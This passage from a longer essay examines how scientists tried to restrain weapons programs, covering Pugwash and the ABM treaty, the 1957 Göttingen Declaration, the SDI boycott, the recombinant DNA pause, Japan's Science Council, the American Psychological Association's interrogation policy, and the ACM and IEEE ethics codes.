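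American scientists who feared nuclear war gave two reasons for opposing defenses against it. To see both, suppose that each side has 1,000 warheads and defenses that can stop 300.

- **Arms race.** If only one side had defenses, 700 of its rival's warheads would still get through. The rival could restore its threat by building 300 more, so the defenses would encourage both sides to build.
- **Crisis.** If both sides have defenses, a side that waits for an attack may face all 1,000 warheads. A side that strikes first and destroys 750 of them on the ground faces only 250, which its defenses could stop. Each government therefore has a reason to strike first if it thinks war is coming.

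In 1964 American scientists put arguments like these to Soviet colleagues. Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, who directed Soviet fusion research, then helped persuade their government to limit ABM systems, according to Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics*. Kubbig (1996) goes further in *Communicators in the Cold War*, arguing that Americans in Pugwash and a smaller US–Soviet study group radically changed the Soviet leadership's position.

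Rani tests the argument step by step in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, drawing mostly on Evangelista's evidence. The American scientists already held the idea before Pugwash and went there to persuade others. There is strong evidence that they persuaded at least one important person, the head of the Soviet delegation. He was deeply skeptical in January 1964 but became more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. Two Americans who met him before and after thought the meetings had changed his mind.

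Those meetings mostly took place outside the conferences, but Pugwash had made them possible. In 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to talk about nuclear policy. They could read one another's articles, but in these the Americans based their arguments on American interests. In person, an American whom Soviet scientists had come to trust could explain to them why limits would serve the Soviet Union as well.

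Rani finds the next step much harder to establish. Soviet participants had personal and institutional links to top leaders, including Leonid Brezhnev, and Soviet officials followed the discussions. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defense, and political leaders noticed the dispute. One Soviet participant was a KGB agent who may have reported to the leadership directly. But there is very little evidence that scientists appealed to leaders directly, and Soviet secrecy makes the lack of evidence hard to interpret.

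Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. They wanted an arms control agreement and could hear the American argument from American officials. They may also have concluded that effective missile defenses were impossible, in which case they gave up very little by agreeing to limits. Rani thinks this about as likely as Evangelista's view that they were still optimistic about the technology and needed the scientists' argument to change course.

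Taken literally, this means the chance that scientists tipped the decision is at most about even, and somewhat lower if American officials would have persuaded the leaders anyway. Rani still considers the case a large success for unofficial diplomacy and accepts that the scientists probably influenced their leaders' attitudes. But when a reader asked whether the talks had been necessary for the treaty, Rani said no, because bargaining might have produced similar limits without them.

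The treaty itself may also have mattered less than its reputation suggests. Neither country was planning a system able to stop a full-scale attack, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972. Rani thinks the treaty mainly helped relations between the two governments, which had publicly endorsed a similar view of deterrence and found later negotiations easier.

### Whose views did the delegates bring?

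Some critics have thought Pugwash influenced the wrong side. In 1961 the staff of a Senate internal security subcommittee published an analysis of the conferences, and some American critics went as far as calling Pugwash a Communist front. Soviet hawks accused it of serving Western imperialism.

The Soviet authorities tried to use Pugwash. They decided which Soviet and Czechoslovak scientists could travel and which topics were suitable. After the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Czechoslovak group begged the Continuing Committee not to discuss the invasion at its 1969 meeting. The committee refused, and the group's participation ended bitterly. The Chinese Communist Party chose its delegates largely for political reliability, told them what line to take, and questioned them when they returned. China withdrew after testing a bomb in 1964.

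Krige doubts that the Western participants were much more independent. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, needed no instructions because he could be counted on to express views already current in Washington. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, could likewise rely on the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. In the early 1960s, the State Department forbade members of one official advisory board to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

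This evidence undermines the idea that scientists met only as individuals. It is weaker evidence that Pugwash had no influence, because a government may listen to a delegate it trusts. If the KGB reported on an argument about missile defense, the argument still reached Moscow. Governments' control probably did more harm by limiting what delegates could say and who could attend.

Pugwash's connections with governments also affected which ideas it could promote. By the 1960s, American and Soviet participants assumed that nuclear weapons would deter war, and discussed how to keep deterrence stable. Some Japanese members, who wanted to abolish the weapons, saw this as close to a betrayal of the manifesto. Krige describes Pugwash's gradual change from a left-wing, dissident body to a more orthodox one. Evangelista adds that the Soviet participants did not accept deterrence at first, and that the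 Americans had to work hard to convince them.

### The Nobel Prize and the later record

In 1995 the Nobel Committee awarded the Peace Prize jointly to Pugwash and Rotblat for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in world politics and eventually eliminate them. Two nominations in the 1960s had failed. The prize is evidence of the organization's standing, but it was given for efforts and doesn't establish how much those efforts changed.

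By then supporters could point to more than the treaties of 1963 and 1972. According to Karnofsky, the last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. One of Gorbachev's advisers, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, had attended the Pugwash conferences. When President Reagan proposed a space-based missile defense in 1983, Velikhov founded a committee of Soviet scientists. According to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, the committee recommended that the Soviet Union use cheaper countermeasures instead of copying the American program.

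A leader's tribute to scientists is good evidence that he listened to them, but not of what he would have done otherwise, and the cheaper option was attractive in any case. Evangelista lists several other conditions that favored cooperation, including rough equality between the two arsenals, the cost of the arms race and memories of the Second World War. He also notes that Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access, whereas American scientists had to compete with other groups but could benefit from popular activism. The same organization therefore had to work differently in each country.

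### A collective that could only persuade

By Stephanie Collins's definition, the Continuing Committee was a collective, because it had a procedure for making decisions and carried them out. The wider circle of participants was more like a coalition. They shared a goal and were disposed to work together, but they had never agreed to let a conference decide what they would do at home, and the Chinese and Czechoslovak delegates could not have promised that.

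Collins's collectivization duty aims at a body that can deal reliably with the problem, and Pugwash could not do that for the arms race. It could offer arguments, which probably had most influence when leaders already had other reasons to accept them. A body able to withhold work would have depended less on leaders' agreement, but it would have needed very different members. Pugwash recruited eminent people with political contacts, many of them professors who did no weapons work, so the laboratories could have carried on if every participant had refused to help. If Pugwash had asked its members to refuse, it would also have lost people like Wiesner, who were useful because governments trusted them.

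The Federation of American Scientists was closer to the workforce. Its founders had worked on the Manhattan Project, and by 1948 it had nearly 2,500 members. It used its standing to lobby rather than to ask members to stop work, so we can't know how many would have done so.

The founders were still justified in building what they did. On Hindriks's account, a person's duty depends on the chance of success, the stakes and the burden. Attending a few conferences and raising tens of thousands of dollars a year was a light burden compared with nuclear war, so even a modest chance of influencing a treaty justified it. It was also lighter than resigning, which may be why so many prominent people agreed to take part.

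It is harder to know whether they should have tried to build something stronger as well. Collins's conditions concern what people could form together, so founding a weak collective does not necessarily fulfill a duty to found an effective one. But a refusal that stopped work in only one country might have given its rival an advantage, and many Western scientists would have declined to join for that reason. To avoid this, organizers would have needed a similar body in the Soviet Union, where the state decided which scientists could attend conferences abroad.

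## What happened when scientists pledged to withhold their work?

Unlike Pugwash, which relied on persuasion, some groups of scientists have promised to withhold their work. Eighteen West German nuclear scientists did so in 1957, as did thousands of American academics in 1985 and 1986. In 1974, leading researchers in a new branch of genetics agreed to pause some of their own experiments and asked everyone else to do the same.

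### Göttingen, 1957

On 5 April 1957, the West German chancellor Konrad Adenauer called tactical nuclear weapons basically a further development of artillery, and said that German troops naturally had to have the newest types. According to the Federation of German Scientists (VDW, 2024), his government was seriously considering nuclear arms for its army or direct access to NATO's. A week later, eighteen scientists published a reply in the main national newspapers.

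Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker led the drafting of the Göttingen Declaration, together with Max Born, who had signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Max von Laue were also among the eighteen signers. According to the text published by the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, some of the eighteen had already raised their concerns privately with members of the government, and they went public once the debate had become public. They explained that a tactical bomb is as destructive as an ordinary atomic bomb. In *Göttingen Declaration, April 12, 1957*, Bopp, Born and colleagues (1957) pledged that none of them would take part in any way in producing, testing or using atomic weapons, but said they would go on working on peaceful atomic energy.

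Only eighteen scientists made the pledge, but a German bomb program would have approached them first. Several advised the government on atomic energy. According to *Atomwaffen für die Bundeswehr* (2007), Hahn was a deputy chairman of the German Atomic Commission, Heisenberg and Otto Haxel represented nuclear scientists on it, and Weizsäcker belonged to its working group on nuclear physics. Still, the professors could not speak for the younger physicists and engineers who would have done most of the work.

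The signers gave up very little. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, so nobody was offering them weapons work, and they had no way to keep American warheads out. The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957) took the refusal as a hint about any future project to build a German bomb. Adenauer met with several of the signers within days. His government then declared that it would not be making nuclear weapons and so had no reason to ask physicists for help, which in effect accepted their refusal without changing his plan.

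The Harvard Crimson's *Arma Virosque* called the scientists' position narrow because it objected to nuclear arms for Germany alone, and assumed that they would eventually agree to military work. West Germany never built a bomb, so nobody tested that prediction. In 1958, a protest movement called "fight the nuclear death" spread across the country. The University of Göttingen describes the declaration as the signal for that movement. But Adenauer had won the election of September 1957 with an absolute majority, and in March 1958 parliament voted to equip the army with modern weapons within NATO. West German forces trained to deliver American warheads under NATO's nuclear sharing.

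The left-wing magazine Ossietzky (2017) says that the government's plan failed and that Germany remained without nuclear weapons except through nuclear sharing. That is a large exception, since sharing was close to what Adenauer had asked for. The 1954 promise and pressure from allies are enough to explain why West Germany built no bomb of its own. The declaration may have made it harder for later governments to change course, since they would have had to recruit physicists who had publicly refused.

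According to Kollert (2000), nearly the same people who signed the statement founded the Federation of German Scientists in 1959.

### The boycott of Star Wars

In March 1983, President Reagan announced that he wanted to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete." The resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), formally began in January 1984. Critics called it Star Wars. The Pentagon planned to spend $26 billion on research and development over five years.

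Physics Today's *SDI* described the main idea in 1987. Lasers on high ground would fire at mirrors in space, which would reflect the beams onto Soviet missiles as they rose. Other weapons would attack the warheads later in flight, after sensors had distinguished them from decoys. Computers would have to run the whole battle in seconds or minutes, without having been used in one before. Program officials told a Senate committee that putting the system in space might take 2,000 shuttle launches, which would take 125 years at the 16 launches a year NASA hoped to reach.

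In May 1985, two young physicists at Cornell, David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, started a campaign against accepting grants from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). At the University of Illinois, John Kogut and Michael Weissman started a similar petition, and the organizers later combined the two. Signers promised neither to solicit nor to accept SDI money. The pledge bound each signer regardless of what the others did.

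The Cornell petition's stated reason was that the program depended crucially on individual scientists and engineers, which implies that enough refusals would stop it. James Ionson, the official in charge of SDI's university research, had in effect supplied the organizers with a second argument. According to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*, he told university researchers that academic participation would lend the program prestige and credibility and make Congress more generous. MIT's president, Paul Gray, objected that the program was using universities as political instruments. The national pledge, whose text the American Physical Society has published, makes the same complaint. The signers could therefore hurt the program by withholding either their skills or their endorsement, and their endorsement mattered even if other people could do their work.

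By October 1985, organizers had brought the pledge to more than 40 campuses, and at 12 of them most of the physics faculty had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that by 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments. At the twenty leading physics departments, 57% of the faculty had signed. In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, Kogut later counted 21 Nobel laureates among nearly 7,000 signers.

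No other boycott discussed here drew nearly as large a share of a field's leaders, but the program needed engineers more than it needed physics professors. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty had signed by the end of September 1985, but the petition had much less support among engineers. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty had shown interest in SDI contracts, according to Physics Today. Simon Worden, an assistant to the program's director, said that only a small percentage of the engineering community had signed, and that very little SDI research was basic research. Worden had reason to play down the boycott, but the campus figures partly support his account.

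Scientists at government and industrial laboratories, who were closer to the weapons, did not sign the pledge and went on working. They had little control over where their funding came from, so for some of them signing would have meant promising to resign. About a dozen of them instead sponsored *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), which asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. By October, more than 2,000 current and former laboratory staff had signed it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'*.

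The academics who signed kept their jobs but gave up a source of research money. That money mattered to some of them. Papers Past's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* quotes an assistant professor, Peter Meyers, saying that military funding was "where the money is these days." Others lost nothing, since a cosmologist, for example, would never have applied for money to study lasers. Ionson said that the vast majority of signers worked in fields that had nothing to do with SDI.

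Scientists who pledged also faced some risk of retaliation. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defense, told a Senate committee that he had little interest in giving Pentagon money, even for basic research, to people who spoke out against its aims.

The program's officials were publicly unworried. They said in the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* that universities had sent 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986, and that they had money for only 10% of them. If so, more than 2,700 proposals would have had to be withdrawn before any grant went unclaimed. The officials did not say how good the proposals were, and a boycott by the best physicists could have lowered the quality of the work without leaving any money unspent. Gronlund herself admitted that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it."

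The organizers also faced disagreement within their own profession, where many physicists opposed deploying SDI but supported the research that the signers were refusing to do. A polling firm hired by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a leading critic of SDI, interviewed 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. They opposed deployment by 62% to 23% but favored basic laboratory research on SDI by 77% to 21%.

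Some opponents at Cornell wanted to ban SDI research from campus but dropped the idea. A Cornell vice president thought they had come to see a ban based on political and moral views as a dangerous precedent. They stopped at the pledge, which kept to Goodin's distinction between helping and letting, since they withdrew their own help but did not prevent colleagues from working.

### What Congress did with the money

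Kogut told the Monitor that the signers hoped to slow the program's growth so that Congress would have time to reassess it. Each year, Congress gave the program less than the administration asked for.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $2.00 billion | $1.62 billion | 19% |
| 1986 | $4.01 billion | $3.11 billion | 22% |
| 1987 | $5.41 billion | $3.53 billion | 35% |

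The first reduction came before the boycott, because fiscal 1985 began in October 1984. The cuts deepened as more people signed, which fits Kogut's claim that the campaign convinced many members of Congress. But the budget more than doubled in two years. The 1987 figure was also about a billion dollars higher than the Pentagon had planned, before Reagan's speech, to spend on missile defense that year.

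Congress had many other reasons to hold back. In May 1986, 49 senators signed a letter objecting that the program was rushing toward a premature decision and that its budget had grown faster than the technology. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, thought SDI was failing for technological, strategic, fiscal and, above all, political reasons. The Scientist's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* also lists anger over the administration's reinterpretation of the ABM Treaty and a technical study by the American Physical Society. Scientists supplied many of the technical arguments, and thousands of signatures probably made those arguments more credible, but nobody can say how much the signatures contributed to the 1987 cut.

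The cuts clearly slowed the work. After the 1986 reduction, program managers shelved space-based lasers and went ahead with only one type of ground-based laser. Later administrations renamed and reshaped the program but kept funding missile defense.

The boycott failed as a strike because the sponsor had more applicants than it could fund. It makes more sense as a public judgment by experts whose endorsement the sponsor had wanted. *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, describes it as a social movement that opposed a rapidly growing research program before any working weapon existed.

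### The recombinant DNA pause

By the early 1970s, biologists could cut DNA with enzymes, join pieces from different species, and put them into bacteria, which copy the DNA as they multiply. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the letter in which scientists proposed the pause, opens with examples of this recombinant DNA. Researchers had already copied frog DNA in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some worried about planned experiments with a virus that causes tumors in animals, because bacteria carrying its genes might escape and infect laboratory workers.

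Several of them wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, whose president turned to Paul Berg, a biochemist planning such an experiment himself. In April 1974, Berg met seven colleagues at MIT, including James Watson and David Baltimore, and they decided to write a letter asking for a pause. Eleven people signed it as a committee of the Academy. *Science* published it on 26 July, and the British journal *Nature* published it too.

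The pause covered only experiments that seemed especially dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* lists those involving animal tumor viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Berg and colleagues asked scientists to put these off "until attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards."

There were only eleven signers, even fewer than the earlier eighteen, but they included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose experiments had helped create the technique. The signers were therefore temporarily giving up some of their own most promising work. They risked losing a discovery to a rival, but they did not risk losing their jobs.

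Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that researchers everywhere observed the pause. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this presumably means that no breach came to light. The claim can only apply to open science, because in the same period the Soviet Union was starting a secret program to engineer germs as weapons, and its scientists had no reason to tell anyone what they were doing.

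The pause ended in February 1975, at a conference at Asilomar, California, organized by Berg, Maxine Singer and Richard Roblin. Lawyers attended along with the scientists, who numbered 150 according to the Library of Medicine and 134 according to Time. The scientists agreed that most experiments could go ahead with safety precautions that matched the risk, and that the most dangerous should wait. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of American biomedical research, took over the restraint that the scientists had begun by issuing rules for those it funded.

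The controversy over recombinant DNA continued, however. In 1977 an interviewer asked Berg whether he had made the right decision. According to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, he answered that it was right "in that time and place," but that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it over again.

### Why the pause held

In one respect, the biologists had the harder task. They needed everyone who could do the experiments to refuse, because a single laboratory could release a dangerous organism, whereas only 51 of the 200 specialists need to refuse.

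| | What a refusal had to prevent | Refusals needed | Refusals obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Göttingen, 1957 | A German bomb, which nobody had officially proposed | Unknown, since no program existed | 18, including leading advisers to the government |
| Star Wars, 1985–86 | Research on missile defense | Enough to leave grants unfilled, with ten proposals for each one | Nearly 7,000, few of them engineers |
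| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Any of the listed experiments | Every capable laboratory | All of them, as far as anyone in open science knows |

The pause held partly because the field was small. A large share of the people able to do the experiments could fit into one conference hall, and many knew one another, so it was easier to learn what others intended, which the 200 specialists find hard. But a small field is not enough. Time compared the pause with a 1939 attempt, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data so that Germany could not use it. That field was even smaller, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway, and the attempt soon collapsed.

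Scientists' dependence on journals and grants probably did more to sustain the pause than the size of the group alone. A biologist who broke the pause could gain credit only by publishing, which would have revealed the breach to the colleagues who reviewed her papers and grant applications. Journals did not need to announce a ban, since scientists could see how editors and reviewers were likely to react. That gave them some assurance that rivals would keep to the pause. By contrast, an engineer working on a classified laser depends on a military sponsor for money and may never publish, so disapproving colleagues have little influence over her.

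A short pause was also easier to keep than an open-ended boycott. The biologists had to wait about seven months after the letter appeared for a conference that would decide what happened next, and they could do other work in the meantime. The signers of the Star Wars pledge promised to refuse money for as long as the program lasted, while nearby colleagues accepted it. Because the 1974 pause was so short, we can't infer much from it about whether biologists would have kept to one lasting ten years.

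The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA experiments probably held mainly because no military sponsor wanted the work done. No official had promised the president a result or was hiring people to replace those who stopped. The National Academy of Sciences had asked for advice and then published it under its own committee's name. In the missile-defense boycott, the signers were trying to stop the sponsor itself, which controlled the money. If the Pentagon had wanted the tumor-virus experiments done quickly, it could have offered grants to any willing biologist, and one acceptance would have ended the pause. The Soviet biological weapons program shows that governments could see a military use for the technique.

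Unlike the physicists, the biologists were also afraid for themselves and the people in their laboratories. They didn't have to agree about Soviet intentions or the stability of deterrence to see a reason to wait. Physicists disagreed about those questions, and the sponsor could always find some who supported the program.

These explanations overlap, and three cases are too few to separate them. Every condition that favored the biologists was absent from the missile-defense boycott, so no comparison shows the effect of changing just one. A six-month boycott of a military program, or a pause in a field with thousands of laboratories, would be more informative. The biologists' pause held, but it is unclear whether it prevented any harm, since the experiments might have been safe. It is equally hard to say what the physicists would have lost by not signing, because Congress was cutting the budget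 before they started.

None of the three groups closely resembles the staff of 200. The Göttingen signers refused a job that did not exist, and the American professors refused grants while keeping their salaries. The biologists mostly stopped their own projects, with the support of the institutions they depended on. The closest match is the laboratory staff of 1986, who already worked for the sponsor or its contractors. Thousands of them signed a criticism of the program, but their organizers never asked them to stop work.

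## What can a professional society do that individual signers cannot?

The scientists who signed the pledges of 1957 and 1985 first had to find one another. Many specialists already belong to a professional society with officers, bylaws and a way of voting. Such a society is a collective in Stephanie Collins's terms, so a worried specialist can start by pressing it to act, which is her duty as a member, before she tries to found a new group. How much that achieves depends on the society's powers.

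A professional society seldom has any say over where its members work, so it can't call them out on strike as a union would. It may have four other powers:

- It can state a norm, by declaring a kind of work wrong or acceptable.
- It can discipline members who break its rules, usually by censuring or expelling them.
- It can give expert judgment on whether a program will work and what harm it may do.
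- It can protect dissenters, for example by backing them in court or vouching for them in public.

A professional society's norms can reach people whom a program's staff have never met. If a society's declaration persuades half of the 150 replacements in the earlier example to stay away, 126 refusals would be enough to delay the program, and the 200 staff could supply that many on their own. A society can also hold a secret ballot, so that its members can settle on a position without anyone having to be the first to take a public stand.

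### Japan's Science Council

The Science Council of Japan is an unusual example, because the state created it in 1949 and scientists cannot simply join. An editorial in The Japan Times (2017) said it had 210 members representing some 840,000 researchers in every field, and that it worked independently although it was part of the Cabinet Office. In 1950 the Council declared that Japanese scientists would never again do research for war. It renewed the vow in 1967, after news that the American military had given the Physical Society of Japan money for a conference.

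In 2015 the defense ministry began offering grants for basic research that might later be useful in military equipment. The budget grew from ¥300 million in the first year to ¥600 million in 2016 and ¥11 billion in 2017, according to an editorial in The Japan Times (2017). The Council set up a panel to decide whether to keep its vows.

In the *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017), the Science Council of Japan's executive affirmed both earlier declarations, but argued mostly from the freedom of research. Ministry officials rather than outside experts supervised the funded projects while they were under way, and the Council feared that the government would steer the work and restrict publication. The statement told universities to set up reviews of proposals that might serve military research, and asked academic societies to write guidelines for their own fields. It did not tell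 anyone not to apply, and the Council could not punish those who did. The French foreign ministry's summary, *Grand débat autour de la recherche à des fins militaires*, describes the statement as a call for caution.

Its effect is visible in the ministry's figures, though less plainly than one might expect. These are the applications by type of institution, from Japan's Ministry of Defense's *安全保障技術研究推進制度 令和７年度の応募状況について* (2025), a notice about the grant scheme:

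| Year | Universities | Public research institutes | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58 | 22 | 29 |
| 2016 | 23 | 11 | 10 |
| 2017 | 22 | 27 | 55 |
| 2020 | 9 | 40 | 71 |
| 2022 | 11 | 36 | 55 |
| 2024 | 44 | 55 | 104 |
| 2025 | 123 | 83 | 134 |

The steepest fall in university applications came in 2016, the year before the new statement, so the statement can't explain it. Companies and public institutes also applied much less that year. The years from 2017 to 2020 are better evidence. With far more money on offer, companies and institutes applied more often, while university applications fell from 22 to 9, as we would expect if the Council's norm, and the reviews it asked universities to set up, were holding academics back. But by 2020 the scheme was receiving more applications in total than in 2015, and the ministry had other applicants to fund.

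The norm then weakened from within when the Council acknowledged in 2022 that civilian and military technologies overlap. Asia Education Review links the 2025 surge to this change and to a new ¥1 billion subsidy that lets scientists pursue their own research. *Университеты Японии отбросили табу на военные исследования*, a summary of a South China Morning Post article from the Russian state outlet Vesti.ru, reports that universities submitted 291 applications in 2026. *Đại học Nhật Bản đổ xô xin tài trợ quốc phòng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô based on The Japan Times, gives a total of 560 applications for 47 grants. If both figures are right, universities submitted just over half of the applications, as they did in 2015.

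The ministry now promises not to restrict publication or let its staff interfere in the content of research. Those promises answer the Council's main complaints. The ministry also mentions outside experts, but they choose the projects, and the Council had objected to how officials supervised the projects afterward. Perhaps the Council's criticism made the scheme more acceptable to academics, which is not what those who wrote the 1950 vow had wanted.

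In 2020 Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six of the Council's nominees, which no prime minister had done before. A law passed in June 2025 turned the Council from a state organization into a special public corporation on 1 October 2026. Jiji Press' *Kato Elected Science Council Head on Shift to Public Corporation* reports that the Council keeps its right to make recommendations to the government, but that the prime minister appoints an evaluation committee and auditors to check its activities and finances. The law also ends the prime minister's role in appointing members, so the Council gains control over its membership but loses some control over how it works. It can still reaffirm its vow, though its members would do so knowing that the prime minister's appointees will assess the Council's activities.

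The government is also working around reluctant campuses. Its 2026 innovation strategy includes plans for research sites outside universities by about fiscal 2030, where scientists from different institutions can work on technology with both civilian and military uses, according to Jiji Press' *「軍民両用」推進へ産学官連携＝政府がイノベーション戦略*.

### The psychologists and the interrogators

The American Psychological Association (APA) has had much more influence over its field, and for a decade its leaders used it in the sponsor's favor. After the attacks of September 2001, military psychologists advised interrogators at the American prison at Guantánamo Bay. When newspapers reported this, the APA appointed a task force on ethics and national security, which met over three days in June 2005. Six of its nine voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies. The task force concluded that psychologists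 could ethically advise on national-security interrogations, provided they took no part in torture. The APA's board adopted the report within days as an emergency measure, without waiting for the Council of Representatives, the association's legislature.

In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association, the society for medical doctors who treat mental illness, told its members not to take part directly in interrogations. The Pentagon responded by preferring psychologists for the job. The psychiatrists' refusal had little effect because the psychologists' profession had just declared the same work acceptable.

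Some opponents inside the APA founded the Coalition for an Ethical Psychology, while others withheld their dues or resigned. Jean Maria Arrigo, a member of the task force, later made public how it had worked. In August 2007 the dissidents asked the Council of Representatives to keep psychologists out of the detention sites except to treat prisoners, but the Council refused. They then used a rule that lets members force a ballot by petition. Their proposal barred psychologists from working where the authorities held people in violation of international law or the U.S. Constitution, unless the psychologists worked for the prisoners or for an independent human-rights group.

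Members approved the ban in September 2008 by 8,792 votes to 6,157. It would have failed if about 1,320 people had switched sides, and those who had resigned in protest could not vote. The ballot also avoided the assurance problem that pledges have, since a military psychologist could vote for the ban without her commanders knowing.

The members had stated a norm but had given the association no way to enforce it. APA officials treated the referendum as a policy outside the ethics code, so nobody could file a complaint against a member who ignored it. Psychologists kept working with interrogators at Guantánamo for another seven years.

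An investigation changed this. In 2014 the journalist James Risen published *Pay Any Price*, which included evidence of close contacts between APA officials and the national-security agencies. The board hired David Hoffman, a Chicago lawyer, to investigate and gave him access to internal emails. His 2015 report concluded that the association's ethics director and other officials had colluded with Pentagon officials in 2005 to keep the guidelines no stricter than the Pentagon's own. Hoffman thought their main motive was to win favor with the Defense Department, one of the largest employers of psychologists. Several people he named reject his findings, and some sued him and the association for defamation.

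A few weeks after the report appeared, the Council of Representatives voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from taking any part in national-security interrogations. By the end of the year, the general in charge of Guantánamo had ordered psychologists to withdraw from a wide range of activities involving detainees. In January 2016 a senior Pentagon official asked the APA to reconsider. The Pentagon complied with the rule while lobbying against it, which suggests the rule was a real constraint.

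Licensing probably explains much of this. An American military psychologist needs a state license, and many state boards base their rules on the APA's ethics code, so a serious breach could end her career outside the armed forces too. The threat of discipline mattered more than actual discipline. In 2013 the APA closed a seven-year-old complaint without charging the Army psychologist it named, who had advised on a harsh interrogation at Guantánamo. The APA could not discipline James Mitchell, a psychologist who helped design the CIA's interrogation program, because he had left the association in 2006.

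The dissidents needed ten years to succeed, and most of them started to organize only after the harshest interrogations were over, too late to help the prisoners of 2002 and 2003. Their success is better evidence that members can win back a society from a sponsor's influence than that a society can stop a program in time.

Capture did not require bribery in this case, because the officials could believe that good relations with the Pentagon were good for psychology, and people with relevant experience were an obvious choice for the task force. Any society that advises on secret programs faces the same difficulty, since the members who know most about them usually work for the sponsor. The society can at least publish those members' affiliations and give them fewer than half of the votes, but the APA did neither at the time.

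### The physicists' report on directed energy

The American Physical Society (APS) also relied on members with ties to the sponsor, but with a different result. In 1983, months after President Reagan's speech on missile defense, the society's council commissioned a study of directed-energy weapons, which are lasers and particle beams meant to destroy missiles from a great distance. Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories led the group, which included scientists from the weapons laboratories. The government gave the group classified briefings and then reviewed its report for secrets, which delayed publication until April 1987.

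The group found that hydrogen-fluoride lasers, which get their energy from a chemical reaction, needed at least a hundred times more power than they had achieved, at an acceptable beam quality, to destroy rising missiles. Excimer lasers, which produce pulses of ultraviolet light, needed at least ten thousand times more energy per pulse. The group estimated that, even in the best circumstances, learning whether such weapons could work and survive an attack would take a decade or more of intensive research.

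The study did not require anyone to refuse anything. This was an advantage because most of the society's members opposed deploying missile defenses but supported research on them, as the 1986 poll had shown. A physicist who wanted the program to continue could still accept its finding that a laser was a hundred times too weak. The campus pledge could attract only people who had already decided against the program, whereas the report had authors from inside the laboratories, and officials could not easily dismiss their figures.

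Program officials called the conclusions of the American Physical Society (APS) study too pessimistic and out of date, and Frederick Seitz, a former APS president, attacked the report publicly. At about the same time, the APS council issued a separate statement opposing any early commitment to deployment. This statement was easier to criticize because it was a judgment about policy, on which physicists had no special authority, and it let the program's supporters portray the technical study as political too.

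The report's influence is hard to isolate. It gave Congress an authoritative reason for caution in a year when many members were already unhappy with the program. Soon afterward the Pentagon chose a first phase based on interceptors that would collide with missiles or warheads, leaving beam weapons for later, but officials had been moving that way since 1986 because interceptors were closer to being ready. The study probably made it harder to promise near-term laser defenses, but it did not end the program or its funding.

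Governments can also ignore expert judgment. In early 2025 an APS panel published another study of missile defense, which found serious obstacles to stopping even a small attack on the United States by North Korean missiles. A few months later President Trump announced a much more ambitious system, the Golden Dome.

### What the computing codes require

Physicists and programmers need no license for most of their work, so no state board will enforce their societies' decisions. The two largest societies for people who build computer systems are the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which adopted its current code of ethics in 2018, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which revised its own in 2020. Members can leave either society and continue doing the same job.

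| | ACM code (2018) | IEEE code (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Avoid harm; if a system is meant to cause harm, make sure the harm is ethically justified | Put the safety, health and welfare of the public first |
| Reporting danger | Report signs of risk; if leaders do not act, whistleblowing may be necessary | Promptly disclose factors that might endanger the public or the environment |
| Artificial intelligence | Take extraordinary care with machine learning; if risks cannot be predicted reliably, reassess often or do not deploy | Help the public understand what intelligent systems can do and what they mean for society |
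| Confidentiality | Keep confidences, but evidence of wrongdoing may go to the appropriate authorities | No general rule on secrecy |
| Colleagues | Raise concerns with people who seem to be breaking the code | Support colleagues in following the code and do not retaliate against those who report a breach |
| Penalty | Up to expulsion | Up to expulsion |

Neither code rules out military work, and neither requires members to refuse a job or to organize. The ACM code comes closer to addressing weapons, since it allows for systems meant to do harm and requires those responsible to ensure that the harm is "ethically justified." A specialist who believes her program is defending the country can sincerely meet that requirement. Each member has to judge whether the harm is justified, so people who disagree about a program will also disagree about whether a colleague has broken the code.

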